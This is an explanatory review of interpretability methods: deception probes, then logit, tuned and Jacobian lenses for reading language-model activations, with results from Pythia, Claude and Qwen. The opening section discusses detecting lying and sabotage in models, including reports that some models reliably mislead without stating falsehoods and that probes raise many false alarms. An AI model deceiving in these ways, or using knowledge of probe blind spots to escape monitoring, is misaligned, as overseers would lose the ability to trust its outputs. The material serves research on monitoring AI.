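Two papers propose ways to do better. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, recommend a separate probe for each type of deception. The choice of training instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in their probes' performance. A single universal probe improved the AUROC by 0.032, while picking the best probe for each type improved it by 0.108. They picked the best probes after seeing the results, so 0.108 is an upper limit, although their tests on synthetic data suggest that it is within reach if the type is known in advance. *Telling FIBS* (2026) instead trains lie detectors on much broader data, with 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of examples, and argues that such probes can detect sabotage and deception that a model never puts into words. About three-quarters of the transcripts come from existing datasets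 with follow-up questions added, and only 5.5% contain written reasoning.

Even a truth probe that caught every lie would miss some deception, because a model can mislead without saying anything false. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) found that some models can do this reliably.

False alarms also limit the use of these probes. Natarajan and colleagues note that earlier deception probes often flagged harmless answers, and a high AUROC doesn't rule this out when lies are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 answers are lies, and a probe catches 95 of them while flagging 1% of the honest answers. It raises 1,094 alarms, of which 999 are false. The probe could still help select answers for a person to check, since about 9% of the flagged answers would be lies, compared with 0.1% of all answers.

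## Reading activations through the model's own output directions

A direct readout takes its direction from the unembedding matrix, which was set during training, before the researcher chose a property to study. The readout therefore can't memorise labels or pick up a confound from labelled examples.

### An output direction is a probe with nothing to fit

Let h be the last-layer activation after the final rescaling, and let A and B be two possible answers, each one token long. The softmax converts their logits into probabilities:

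`P(A) = exp(w_A · h + b_A) / S`

`P(B) = exp(w_B · h + b_B) / S`

Here w_A and w_B are the output directions of the two tokens, and b_A and b_B are offsets, which many models leave out. S is the sum of the same exponential over every token in the vocabulary. Dividing the first line by the second cancels S, and taking the logarithm gives the log-odds of A over B:

`log [P(A) / P(B)] = (w_A − w_B) · h + (b_A − b_B)`

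This is the margin from the earlier comparison of "is" and "are", plus any offsets. Because S cancels, it holds for the full vocabulary, not just for a softmax over two tokens. The output layer therefore contains a ready-made linear probe for every pair of tokens.

Take the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and suppose that the last-layer activation is h = (2, −1, 0.5). Let the output direction of "8" be (1, 0, 2) and that of "6" be (0.5, 1, 0), with no offsets:

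`logit of "8" = 2 + 0 + 1 = 3`

`logit of "6" = 1 − 1 + 0 = 0`

The difference between the two rows is (0.5, −1, 2), and its dot product with h is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The model therefore gives "8" about 20 times (e³) the probability of "6". If these were the only two tokens, their probabilities would be 95% and 5%. A third token with a logit of 2 would reduce them to 71% and 3.5%, but their ratio would still be about 20.

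Pythia-1B's output directions form about 1.27 billion such pairs. The researcher only has to choose which tokens stand for the property. This is easy for the number of legs but harder for a property like deception, which has no obvious pair of answer words.

### Three ways to read earlier layers

The output matrix fits the last layer. At an earlier layer, the residual stream still lacks whatever the remaining layers will add:

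`h_final = h + (everything the later layers add)`

Three methods replace the later layers with something simpler. They then apply the model's own normalization and output matrix, W_U, to the result x:

`readout = softmax(W_U norm(x))`

| Method | x | What the researcher has to compute | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | `h` | Nothing | All layers use the same coordinates |
| Tuned lens | `M h + c` | A matrix and an offset per layer, by training | A good guess at the final prediction reveals what the activation holds |
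| Jacobian lens | `J h` | A matrix per layer, by averaging derivatives | One average linear map is a fair summary of the later layers in any context |

### The logit lens

In 2020, a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist applied GPT-2's output matrix to the activations of its intermediate layers and described the results in *interpreting GPT*. The earliest layers often gave nonsense, somewhat later layers gave words of roughly the right kind, and the rest refined these guesses. In a passage about the model GPT-3, the words "GPT-3, an" led to early guesses such as "enormous" and "massive". After "aut", the top guess was "oreceptor" for some layers before it changed to "oregressive", which completes "autoregressive".

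This lens takes the least computation of the three. Reading one activation in Pythia-1B takes about 103 million multiplications, the same as the model's own output step, and the lens needs no fitting beforehand.

The logit lens can give nonsense for a network even when its outputs stay exactly the same. Suppose that an earlier layer in the spider example holds the same three numbers with the first two swapped, (−1, 2, 0.5), and that a later layer swaps them back. The logit lens then gives "8" a logit of 0 and "6" a logit of 1.5, so the wrong answer scores higher even though the activation contains everything the model needs for the right one.

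nostalgebraist suggested two reasons why GPT-2 mostly keeps the same coordinates. Each layer adds to the vector, so the vector stays as it is unless the layer has learned to change it. Training also penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

These reasons hold better for some models than for others. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens extracted little from BLOOM, GPT-Neo and a small OPT model. In BLOOM and OPT, the top token at more than half of the layers was often the input token, whereas GPT-2's layers had almost never resembled the input. In Pythia-12B, the covariance matrices of the activations differed more between layers that were farther apart, so the coordinates drift with depth. A few activation entries with very high variance appear only at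 some layers and distort the readout further.

The lens is also systematically biased towards some tokens over others. Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over a dataset, once with the lens and once with the model's final output, and measured the KL divergence between the two averages. This is the number of extra bits per token needed to encode text from one distribution using a code designed for the other. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the divergence was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By comparison, the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared differed by only 0.0068 bits. With a bias as large as GPT-Neo's, successive readouts can't represent a guess that improves as evidence comes in, because anyone who knows the bias can predict which way the guess will move.

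### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues corrected for both problems by training a matrix M and an offset c for each layer. The offset stands in for the average of what the later layers add, which the logit lens sets to zero. The matrix converts the layer's coordinates into those of the last layer. M starts as the identity matrix, so the tuned lens starts out as the logit lens. Training then minimises

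`average KL(final prediction ‖ lens prediction)`

over ordinary text. The target is the model's own prediction, so the researcher needs no labels.

Training the translators took 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. For Pythia-1B, one layer's translator has about 4.2 million parameters, while a new output matrix for that layer would have 103 million. Belrose and colleagues found that new output matrices were slower to train and often worked less well. Reading the attention and MLP outputs separately requires more translators, and according to *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026), a full set approaches half the size of the model.

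In models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted the next token much better than the logit lens, with far less bias. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model made from LLaMA 13B, with little or no loss of performance. Belrose and colleagues then found the directions that most influenced the lens's output and ablated them in the model. These directions also tended to have an unusually large influence on the model's output, so the lens relies on features that affect the model's own predictions.

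"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" argues that training the lens to match the model's final output keeps it from learning more than the model has learned, which can happen when researchers train a probe on true labels. This is right about the model as a whole, but the lens at layer 10 can still learn to predict what later layers will compute, and the loss encourages it to do so.

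A tuned lens loses even the first safeguard when it is trained on a different target. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) used text from simple random processes, for which the researchers could calculate the true next-token probabilities. They trained tuned lenses to predict these probabilities instead of the model's output, and warn that such a lens may bring out mechanisms that the model doesn't use. They also trained lenses on shuffled and random targets, which serve the same purpose as a control task for a probe.

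### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, proposed a map that doesn't depend on predicting the output. Their employer, Anthropic, announced it on 6 July 2026 in *A global workspace in language models*.

A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Here, the entry in row i and column j is the rate at which entry i of the last-layer vector changes when entry j of an earlier activation changes slightly. The lens uses an average of these matrices:

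`J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)`

The average runs over many prompts, every position t, and every position t′ from t to the end of the prompt. A Jacobian from a single prompt reflects both a general tendency to make the model say a word and how that prompt uses the word. Averaging is meant to keep only the general tendency.

In the example with exchanged numbers, a small change to the first entry causes an equal change in the second entry of the last layer, and vice versa. J is therefore the matrix that exchanges the first two entries. It turns (−1, 2, 0.5) back into (2, −1, 0.5), and the lens correctly favours "8". The readout is still a linear probe, apart from the normalization, because

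`(w_A − w_B) · (J h) = [Jᵀ(w_A − w_B)] · h`

Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. In the example, the probe's weights at the earlier layer are (−1, 0.5, 2), and their dot product with (−1, 2, 0.5) is again 3.

The matrices for all layers come from one procedure:

1. Run the model on a prompt and store the activations at every layer and position.
2. Pick one entry of the last-layer vector and add up its values over all positions in the prompt.
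3. Run backpropagation, the method that also computes derivatives during training, to find how this sum depends on every entry of every stored activation. A token can only affect its own position and later ones, so earlier positions contribute nothing.
4. Average the derivatives over the positions of the stored activations. For each layer, the result is one row of that prompt's Jacobian.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every other entry of the last-layer vector.
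6. Average the resulting matrices over all prompts. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each.
7. To read an activation, multiply it by its layer's J, apply the normalization and the output matrix, and sort the tokens by score.

For activations with 4,096 entries, computing J takes about 4.1 million backward passes with 1,000 prompts and about 41,000 with ten. In Gurnee and colleagues' tests, a lens made from ten prompts already did better than the logit and tuned lenses. Once the researcher has J, each reading takes only one more matrix multiplication than a logit lens reading.

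*REVEAL* (2026) points out that the published code adds up the effects on later positions, as in step 2, while the formula averages them. If all pairs of positions count equally and all prompts are equally long, the two versions differ by a constant factor, which the normalization removes. *REVEAL* also notes that averaging the Jacobians of the last-layer vector isn't the same as averaging the effects on the logits, because the normalization between that vector and the logits depends on the context. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues took the derivatives of the second-to-last layer instead of the last, which sometimes gave less noisy readouts.

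The logit lens is the special case in which J is the identity matrix. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that the two lenses agree at the last layer, where J is exactly the identity.

### Finding concepts that the model never writes

To test which lens best reveals what an activation holds partway through a computation, a researcher can't rely on the final prediction and needs prompts where the model must work out something that appears in neither the question nor the answer. In the spider prompt, this is the word "spider".

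Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of such prompts: multi-step factual questions, associations, multilingual prompts, arithmetic with an order of operations, rhyming poetry and typos. They knew the unspoken word in each case, and it was always a single token. They applied each lens at one chosen position in each prompt, at every layer they studied.

A lens recovers a word at k if the word is among its top k tokens at any layer. If four words have best ranks of 1, 3, 8 and 40, the lens recovers 25% of them at k = 1 and 75% at k = 10. Gurnee and colleagues plotted this share against the logarithm of k. The lens's score is the area under this curve, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the right word first gets 1.

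In Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-step questions and associations, and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens came last, and it recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry, where the next token was only a full stop or a new line.

Luck can't explain much of this result, even though accepting a word from any layer gives each lens many chances to find it. The top ten tokens at 25 layers include at most 250 different tokens, or 0.5% of a vocabulary of 50,000.

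One of the multi-step prompts leads through "Mars" to the answer "red". Gurnee and colleagues chose it to illustrate how the other two lenses fail:

| Lens | Top token at successive depths |
|---|---|
| Jacobian | "color", then "Mars", then "red" |
| Logit | Fragments such as "vah" and "valea" up to 58% of the model's depth, then "Mars" and "red" |
| Tuned | "red" from 38% of the depth onward |

"Mars" did appear in the tuned lens's readout, but at lower ranks.

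*J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reports a test of a similar prompt, "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", on the open model Gemma-3-4b, which has 34 layers. With the Jacobian lens, "Spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to 24. The logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26 and "eight" at layer 29. This is a single hand-picked prompt, but anyone can repeat the test, which isn't possible with Anthropic's own models.

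Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the directions affect the model's output. For each lens, they removed the unspoken word's direction from the activation and measured the KL divergence between the model's outputs with and without it. On the multi-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction changed the output about twice as much as removing the logit or tuned lens's direction. Part of this difference is built in, because the Jacobian lens picks directions by their average effect on the output. But those averages came from ordinary text, so the result shows that they carry over to a different kind of prompt.

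The lenses ranked in nearly the opposite order at predicting the next token. The tuned lens was best at every depth, as its training would suggest, and the Jacobian lens was worst through most of the network. Barez and colleagues also distinguish the logit and tuned lenses, which mainly estimate which token comes next, from the Jacobian lens, which describes how an activation influences the output.

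The lenses also differ in the depths at which they are informative. The table summarises what Gurnee and colleagues found in Sonnet 4.5:

| Depth | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 33% | Noise | A guess that hardly depends on the input | Noise |
| 38% to 58% | Mostly noise | The expected output | Unspoken words begin to appear |
| 62% to 92% | Unspoken words | The expected output | Unspoken words |
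| Last few layers | The next token | The next token | The next token |

The first row shows how a lens can predict well without using information from the activations. In the early layers, the tuned lens's matrix M was nearly the identity, and without the offset c its readout almost matched the logit lens's. The tuned lens predicted better because of c, which is the same for every input.

Despite these results, Gurnee and colleagues consider the logit lens very useful in practice, because in later layers it finds much of the same content as the Jacobian lens. They found that the tuned lens added nothing useful to the other two. The Jacobian lens can also miss properties that a model uses, such as the length of a line of text.

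### Why the tuned lens skips to the answer

The tuned lens learns which final predictions tend to follow an activation, so it can output a prediction that the activation doesn't yet encode. For example, if an activation encodes "spider" and the model usually goes on to output "8", the lens's best prediction is "8", even if no layer has yet computed the number of legs.

Neel Nanda explains the difference in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited him to write. Nanda leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the 2023 Othello study. He treats the tuned lens as a form of linear regression, which finds what usually accompanies a concept by the last layer, including everything that later layers derive from it. A derivative describes the effect of a tiny increase in the concept. Such an increase is too small to switch a later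 computation on or off, so the derivative mostly reflects what is already in the activation.

A small example shows how the two can differ. Let x be the strength of "spider" in an activation, equal to 1 in prompts about spiders and 0 in all others. The later layers add x to the score for "spider" and, if x is greater than 0.5, add 3 to the score for "8".

| | Score for "spider" | Score for "8" |
|---|---|---|
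| Last layer when x = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Last layer when x = 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Slope found by regression | 1 | 3 |
| Derivative at x = 0 and at x = 1 | 1 | 0 |

A lens based on regression ranks "8" above "spider", while a lens based on derivatives finds only "spider".

A probe can mislead in the same way as the tuned lens. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on a middle layer to predict whether the answer is "8", and all the positive examples are about spiders. The probe can succeed by detecting "spider", and the researcher may conclude that the model has already worked out the number of legs. Testing the probe on prompts about scorpions, which also have eight legs, would expose the error.

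Nanda's explanation depends on how the activations are distributed. A result called Stein's lemma states that, for a normally distributed vector x and a smooth function g,

`average of ∇g(x) = Σ⁻¹ × average of g(x)(x − μ)`

where ∇g is the vector of derivatives of g, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of x. The left side is an average derivative, as in the Jacobian lens. The right side is the slope that linear regression would find, so for normally distributed activations the two methods agree. If x in the example followed a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the threshold were a steep but smooth step, both methods would give a slope of about 2.4 for "8" and 1 for "spider". Both lenses would then skip to the answer. The derivative avoids this in the original example only because x is never near the threshold.

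*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) uses a result of this kind to connect the Jacobian lens to the best linear readout and works out how the two differ when activations aren't normally distributed. Real activations seem to be far from normal. In their contribution to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) describe the activity that the lens picks out as highly non-normal and "spiky".

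The lemma also assumes that the output depends on x alone. In a transformer, attention brings in information from other positions. If that information is correlated with x, regression attributes its effect to x, just as a probe does with a confound. The derivative with respect to one activation avoids this problem because it holds the activations at other positions in that layer fixed.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the connection with a set of linear discriminant probes they call a template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write short passages that ended just before the word. They then computed one discriminant direction per word from the activations at the ends of these passages. By Stein's lemma, these directions should approximate those of the Jacobian lens. The two lenses did about equally well on single-token words, but the template lens sometimes skipped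 to the answer in early layers, as the tuned lens does.

The template lens can also read words of several tokens. In a transcript about blackmail, the Jacobian lens showed only the fragment "black", while the template lens showed the whole word. But the researcher has to choose the words beforehand and run the model a few hundred times for each one.

Nanda attributes the Jacobian lens's higher test scores than the logit lens mainly to future tokens, rather than to its use of derivatives. After a model processes "Michael Jordan", its activations represent basketball, although "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word. The Jacobian lens can detect this because J includes effects on later positions. In Gurnee and colleagues' tests, versions of the lens restricted to the current position beat the logit lens only slightly. The tests may understate the advantage of these versions, because they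 count a word as recovered if a lens finds it at any layer, and the logit lens works well in late layers. Gurnee and colleagues told Nanda that even the restricted lens looked better than the logit lens in earlier layers.

The missing future tokens can't fully explain the tuned lens's low scores, because the restricted Jacobian lens lacked them too and still beat the logit lens, which beat the tuned lens.

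### Replication on an open model

Anthropic gave Nanda an advance draft, and he and two researchers he mentors, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with open weights. They computed J from 25 prompts of 128 tokens and left out the first four tokens of each, whose activations were unusually large. They had to write new test prompts to suit a weaker model. They judged each set by how highly the lens ranked the unspoken word and by whether swapping that word's direction for another's changed the answer accordingly.

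| Prompt set | Result in Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Multilingual | Replicated, both for reading and for swapping |
| Typos | Replicated |
| Associations | Low scores, but related words ranked much higher than others |
| Multi-step questions | Some effect, but swapping the answer's direction always worked better |
| Poetry | Failed |
| Arithmetic | Failed |

Nanda counts the associations as a success because only one word was accepted as correct for each prompt, which made the task very hard. He bases this judgement on reading individual examples. He thinks the two failures could be due to mistakes in the replication or to the model's weaker abilities.

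The result for multi-step questions matters most, because the "Mars" and "spider" examples are multi-step questions. If swapping "France" changes the answer no more than swapping "Paris" does, the direction for "France" may work only because it partly overlaps with the one for "Paris". Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and contained many such closely related pairs. In Sonnet 4.5, swaps of the unspoken word took effect at earlier layers than swaps of the answer, which is evidence against this explanation for that model. The replication supports the lens as a general tool, but it doesn't confirm that the finding about multi-step reasoning holds outside Anthropic's models.

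A coding agent implemented the method from the paper with few problems. Computing a lens from four prompts for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters took about an hour on eight H200 chips. Nanda recommends testing any new lens on questions the model can answer without writing out its reasoning.

Qwen's vocabulary contains whole Chinese phrases as single tokens, including one that means "what does it mean". The replication also found that the lens ranked such tokens highly on sentences whose meaning or genre was unclear, such as crossword clues and isolated lines of verse, a pattern it couldn't have shown in a model with a mostly English vocabulary. The tokens appeared less often when added text made the meaning clear. When Nanda and his colleagues steered the model away from these tokens, it recognised puns and rhymes less often. They call this result preliminary because they selected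 the prompts by hand and steering can disrupt a model in other ways.

Nanda expects the lens to miss some concepts and produce many false positives. He would use it at the start of an investigation to form hypotheses about why a model behaved as it did, then test them by other means.

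## When the direct readout is what misleads

A direct readout can miss something that a network has learned and uses. This can happen when the output matrix is still developing, when the model uses a property without being about to output a word for it, when the vocabulary has no single token for the concept, or when the activation is in a form that the readout doesn't fit.

### An output matrix that is still learning

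Training changes a model's output matrix along with its activations, so a new answer can come from either. He and colleagues split the change in a token's logit between two checkpoints into three parts:

`Δlogit = Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw`

Here h and w are the activation and the token's output direction at the earlier checkpoint, and Δ is the change since then. The term Δh · w is the effect of changing only the activation, and h · Δw is the effect of changing only the output direction. The term Δh · Δw appears only when both change.

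The formula also applies to the margin between two tokens. In the earlier two-number example, the activations (1, 3) for plurals and (−1, 3) for singulars both gave a margin of −3, because the row for "are" minus the row for "is" was (0, −1). If training changes the row difference to (4, −1) and leaves the activations alone, the margin becomes 1 for plurals and −7 for singulars, and every answer is right. Someone who watched only the answers would conclude that the model had just learned to recognise plural subjects, although its activations already separated them from singular ones before the change.

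To tell these cases apart in Pythia, He and colleagues kept each activation fixed and multiplied it by the output matrices of other checkpoints. They tried every matrix in their series except the model's own and the final one. They chose the best matrix on half the test items and scored it on the other half. They also trained a linear probe on the same last-layer activations.

The table shows three kinds of agreement task. "Fixed phrases" are 320 prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet", in which the noun nearest the verb is always singular. "Varied phrases" are 2,000 prompts such as "The judge by the street", in which that noun can be singular or plural. "Relative clause" prompts are like "The author that admires the senators". Random guessing would get 50% right.

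| Model and task | Probe, step 0 | Probe, step 512 | Own matrix, step 512 | Best other matrix, step 512 | Own matrix, step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, fixed phrases | 45% | 97% | 50% | 49% | 100% |
| Pythia-1B, varied phrases | 53% | 98% | 48% | 48% | 93% |
| Pythia-1B, relative clause | 56% | 100% | 22% | 39% | 55% |
| Pythia-6.9B, fixed phrases | 60% | 93% | 50% | 49% | 100% |
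| Pythia-6.9B, varied phrases | 43% | 95% | 49% | 48% | 90% |

At step 512, the probes could read the subject's number almost perfectly, while the models' own matrices did no better than chance. This gap may have been brief, because on the fixed and varied phrases the models' own accuracy had already risen by step 1,000, the next checkpoint that He and colleagues measured.

The column for other matrices shows that none of the intermediate matrices read the number from the step-512 activations. If the model's own matrix had only needed more training, a matrix from later in training should have been able to. The activations probably also had to change before the probe's direction lined up with the difference between the two answer rows.

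The evidence for a late matrix is stronger in ordinary next-token prediction. He and colleagues tested Pythia-1B on Wikipedia text in nine languages. Replacing the step-256 matrix with the one from step 1,000 lowered the loss on step-256 activations by 1.50 nats per token, or about 2.2 bits. For step-512 activations, the gain was 0.15 nats. Most of the 1.50-nat gain came from languages that are rare in Pythia's training data. On English, which made up 2.3% of the test tokens, the step-1,000 matrix raised the loss on step-256 activations by 0.73 nats, and the best matrix lowered it by only 0.05.

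A swap can also succeed or fail because of the coordinates each checkpoint uses. A model could double one entry of its normalized activation and halve the matching column of its output matrix without changing any logit, but a matrix from another checkpoint would then give different scores. He and colleagues therefore repeated the swaps after rotating each borrowed matrix as a whole to match the model's own as closely as possible. The next-token gains remained, but on the fixed phrases, where the final matrix had raised accuracy on step-1,000 activations from 80% to 92.5%, accuracy fell to 56.6% after the rotation. The change from "is" to "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" is one of these cases, so it is weak evidence that the final matrix had learned something about grammar that the early one lacked.

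### Controls on the probes, and gaps that remained

He and colleagues' conclusion depends on the probes, so they checked them. They kept prompts with the same subject noun in the same fold. They also trained some probes on shuffled labels, and others on the prompt's words or random numbers instead of activations. With shuffled labels, accuracy stayed below 56% on the agreement, name and number tasks. On the fixed phrases in Pythia-6.9B, the word and random-number probes stayed near chance.

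The most useful control was the probe at step 0, before any training. In one task, a model reads "Lisa and Jane went to the store. Jane waited. Lisa gave the ring to" and has to choose between the two names. A probe on the untrained Pythia-6.9B got 92% right, so a high probe score early in training doesn't show that the model has learned anything about who receives the ring. The gap also didn't appear on a test of "himself" and "herself", where the probe and the model's own answers improved together.

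Some gaps remained at the end of training, and none of the intermediate matrices closed them. These are the results for Pythia-6.9B:

| Task | Probe, step 0 | Probe, final | Own matrix, final | Best other matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The author that admires the senators" | 73% | 100% | 75% | 79% |
| "The author that the senators admire" | 73% | 100% | 91% | 93% |
| Which number is greater? | 86% | 100% | 63% | 82% |
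| Which number is smaller? | 86% | 100% | 45% | 66% |
| Is this comparison true or false? | 89% | 99% | 51% | 66% |

The number tasks show the largest gaps but provide the weakest evidence, because the probe could learn a rough value for each number and compare the values itself. That would explain why it did so well on an untrained network. The relative clauses are better evidence, especially in Pythia-1B, where the probe on "The author that admires the senators" started at 56% and reached 100%, while the finished model chose the right verb only 79% of the time. He et al. do not explain why these gaps persist.

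A correct choice between two tokens can also make a model look better than it is. On the same relative clauses, the fully trained Pythia-6.9B gave the right verb a higher probability than the wrong one in 75% of prompts, but the right verb was never the most probable token in the whole vocabulary.

### When the matrix takes shape

He and colleagues also tracked the matrix itself. They represented every row at 32 checkpoints as a sum of a few shared directions, called features, and let each feature change direction and strength over training. They combined six measures of change, such as how far the features rotated, into one score. In three Pythia models, the score peaked between steps 512 and 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. The peak fell in this window for 20 of the 21 sets of features they fitted to Pythia, and in an adjacent window for the other. In OLMo-2-7B, a model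 from another family, the score peaked 1% to 3% of the way through the main training phase, but the peak was not clearly distinguishable from chance (p = 0.12).

The rows become organised by meaning at about the same time. He and colleagues trained linear probes on the rows of Pythia-160M to recognise 35 categories of words, such as nouns for animals. The median accuracy rose from 50% before training to 87% at the end, and 33 of the categories improved most between steps 128 and 1,000. When all forms of a word, such as "dog" and "Dog", were kept together in either the training set or the test set, the final median was 84%.

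To test whether the matrix's own speed of learning matters, they trained small models with 31 million parameters from the same starting weights on the same text. Three of the models differed only in the learning rate of the output matrix:

| Learning rate of the matrix | Step at which the median feature was strongest | Gap closed by step | Final loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 128 | 2,048 | 3.41 |
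| Normal | 64 | 1,024 | 3.38 |
| Four times | 32 | 1,024 | 3.37 |

The gap is the difference between how well a probe and the model itself predict which of four frequency classes the next token belongs to. At steps 256 and 512, it was largest in the model with the slowest matrix and smallest in the one with the fastest. At step 128, the loss of the model with the fastest matrix was 1.20 nats lower than the normal model's, but this lead had almost vanished by the end. Comparing two training methods after a few hundred steps could therefore favour the one with the faster matrix, even if both produce equally good models. A fourth model, with half the usual warm-up period, had the same feature timing as the normal one.

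This experiment changes the matrix during training, which swaps between saved checkpoints cannot do, but it also changes the activations. He and colleagues trained each model only once. The matrix holds about 42% of the parameters in these models, versus about 10% in Pythia-1B. They did not test grammar in these runs, so the runs don't show that a matrix that learns faster would close the agreement gaps sooner.

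If a probe succeeds, the model's own readout fails, and a matrix from a later checkpoint reads the same activations correctly, the model's readout matrix is probably lagging behind its activations. He et al. recommend reporting all three results, along with the probe's score at step 0. It is best to try several matrices, because any one can be faulty. On Pythia-1B activations from step 47,000, the matrix from step 116,000 gave more than twice the loss of the matrix from step 102,000, and the next matrix in the series brought the loss most of the way back down. This explanation applies mainly to early checkpoints. Later in training, a model's own matrix or one from a neighbouring checkpoint reads its activations best.

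### Properties that a model uses without naming them

Even a fully trained output matrix can fail to show a property that the network uses, because the network can use a property without preparing to output its name, just as a writer can keep a story in the past tense without thinking of the words "past tense".

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests this with pairs of questions about the same passage. One question asks Claude Sonnet 4.5 to predict the next word, which requires the right tense. The other asks when the events took place. Gurnee and colleagues put the question before the passage, so it could affect how the model processed every word. They applied the Jacobian lens throughout the passage and looked for "past" among the top ten tokens. The model used the past tense correctly when it continued the passage, but "past" never appeared in the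 lens. When the model had to say when the events took place, "past" appeared while it was still reading.

In another pair, the passage called for an adjective. When the model continued it with "unacceptable", neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the lens. When the model was asked for the next word's part of speech, adjective-related tokens appeared at three positions. Gurnee and colleagues give four more examples, on British or American spelling, formality, singular or plural, and tone. In each, the name of the property appeared at few or no positions when the model had to continue the text, and at several when it had to name the property.

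The passage is identical in both conditions, so the question must cause the difference. But the six examples were selected, and the correct continuations are only indirect evidence that the model represents the tense in a usable form. It would also help to count wrong labels such as "present", because a question about time might bring up time-related words in general.

A larger test with 11 passages supports the same explanation. The model had to continue passages whose lines were roughly equal in length, starting a new line at the right point. It did so on nearly every trial, although almost no numbers appeared in the lens. When the model had to state the length of a line instead, numbers appeared at many positions. They appeared at even more when it had to give only the first letter of the number, such as "F" for "forty-six", so the numbers in the lens weren't just the model's upcoming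 output. Swapping the lens directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties changed both kinds of answer but did not move the line break, so the model must have tracked the length in some other form when continuing the passage.

The lens may miss many properties of this kind. Gurnee and colleagues approximated each activation with a small number of the lens's token directions, typically about 25. These directions accounted for at most 10% of the variation in the activations, after subtracting what random directions would explain. Much of the rest was information about syntax and other low-level bookkeeping. The share of variation doesn't measure importance, but the remaining variation could include many properties that a list of words won't show.

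If the model's behaviour depends on a property whose name is missing from the lens's output, a researcher can ask the model to name the property and apply the lens to the same passage again. If the name now appears, the lens can detect it, and it was missing before because of the task. But the new question also changes the activations, so this doesn't reveal how the model represented the property the first time. A probe trained on activations from the original task can test that without changing the prompt.

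### Concepts without a token of their own

The lenses score single tokens, and many concepts don't have one. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads, appears in the Jacobian lens as "prompt" and "injection", and a person reading the output has to notice that the two belong together. "Photosynthesis" appears only as "phot", which could equally be the start of "photon".

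Gurnee and colleagues tested the Jacobian lens on 126 multi-step questions whose unspoken word was one to four tokens long. It did well with single tokens, but the share of words it ranked in its top ten fell sharply as the words got longer. Averaging the scores of a word's tokens did not help. Their template lens, which has one direction for each whole word, did about equally well at every length.

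The model represented the longer words even though the token lens did not show them. Asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model answered "Russian". Replacing the template direction for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven" changed the answer to "German". The same swap using the directions for the first tokens, "tch" and "beeth", did not change the answer to "German".

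Because the template lens needs a list of words in advance, Gurnee and colleagues also trained a model, called an oracle, to suggest short phrases whose directions add up to something close to the activation. When Claude Haiku 4.5 read code that deleted entries from a dictionary while looping over it, one phrase was "delete keys while iterating". On average, the phrases explained 31% of the variation in the activations after rescaling. The method requires training two extra models, and a model trained to describe activations can suggest things that aren't in them. To limit this, Gurnee and colleagues froze the model that turns phrases into directions before training the oracle.

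A readout in words may fail even when each word is a single token. Swapping one small number's lens direction for another's often failed to change the model's answer, even though many of those numbers are single tokens. The model may calculate with numbers in a form that doesn't match the directions for saying them. A list of words also doesn't show whether the model has connected the concepts in it, such as "spider", "legs" and "eight".

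Word fragments in a direct readout, or several related tokens with no clear top choice, suggest that the concept has no token of its own. A linear probe is a simple check, because its label can be any concept a researcher can define, even one whose name takes several tokens.

### Early layers and common tokens

Gurnee and colleagues don't know why the Jacobian lens gives mostly noise in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers. These layers may contain nothing that the model could put into words, or they may contain such information but the lens can't read it. The lens's token directions there nearly all lie in a small part of the activation space, so information elsewhere hardly affects the scores.

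One of their experiments shows that a layer can hold a word's identity while the lens misses it. They replaced the input vector for a country in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" with a mixture of the vectors for two countries:

`(1 − α) e_B + α e_A`

The input is country B when α is 0 and country A when α is 1. In the early layers, the activation moved smoothly from its value for B to that for A as α increased, so it carried information about the country. Yet in the very first layers, neither country's name ranked highly in the lens, even when the input was a single country. From about 38% of the way through the model, the activation switched abruptly from one country to the other. The readouts become meaningful at about the same depth, which suggests that something in the model does change there, but doesn't show that the earlier layers lack information.

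At any depth, common tokens can outrank informative ones. In GPT-2, the final normalization ends by adding a fixed vector b, which contributes `w_token · b` to each token's logit whatever the activation contains. This contribution tends to be larger for common tokens, so commas and common words will rank highest if the rest of the readout is weak.

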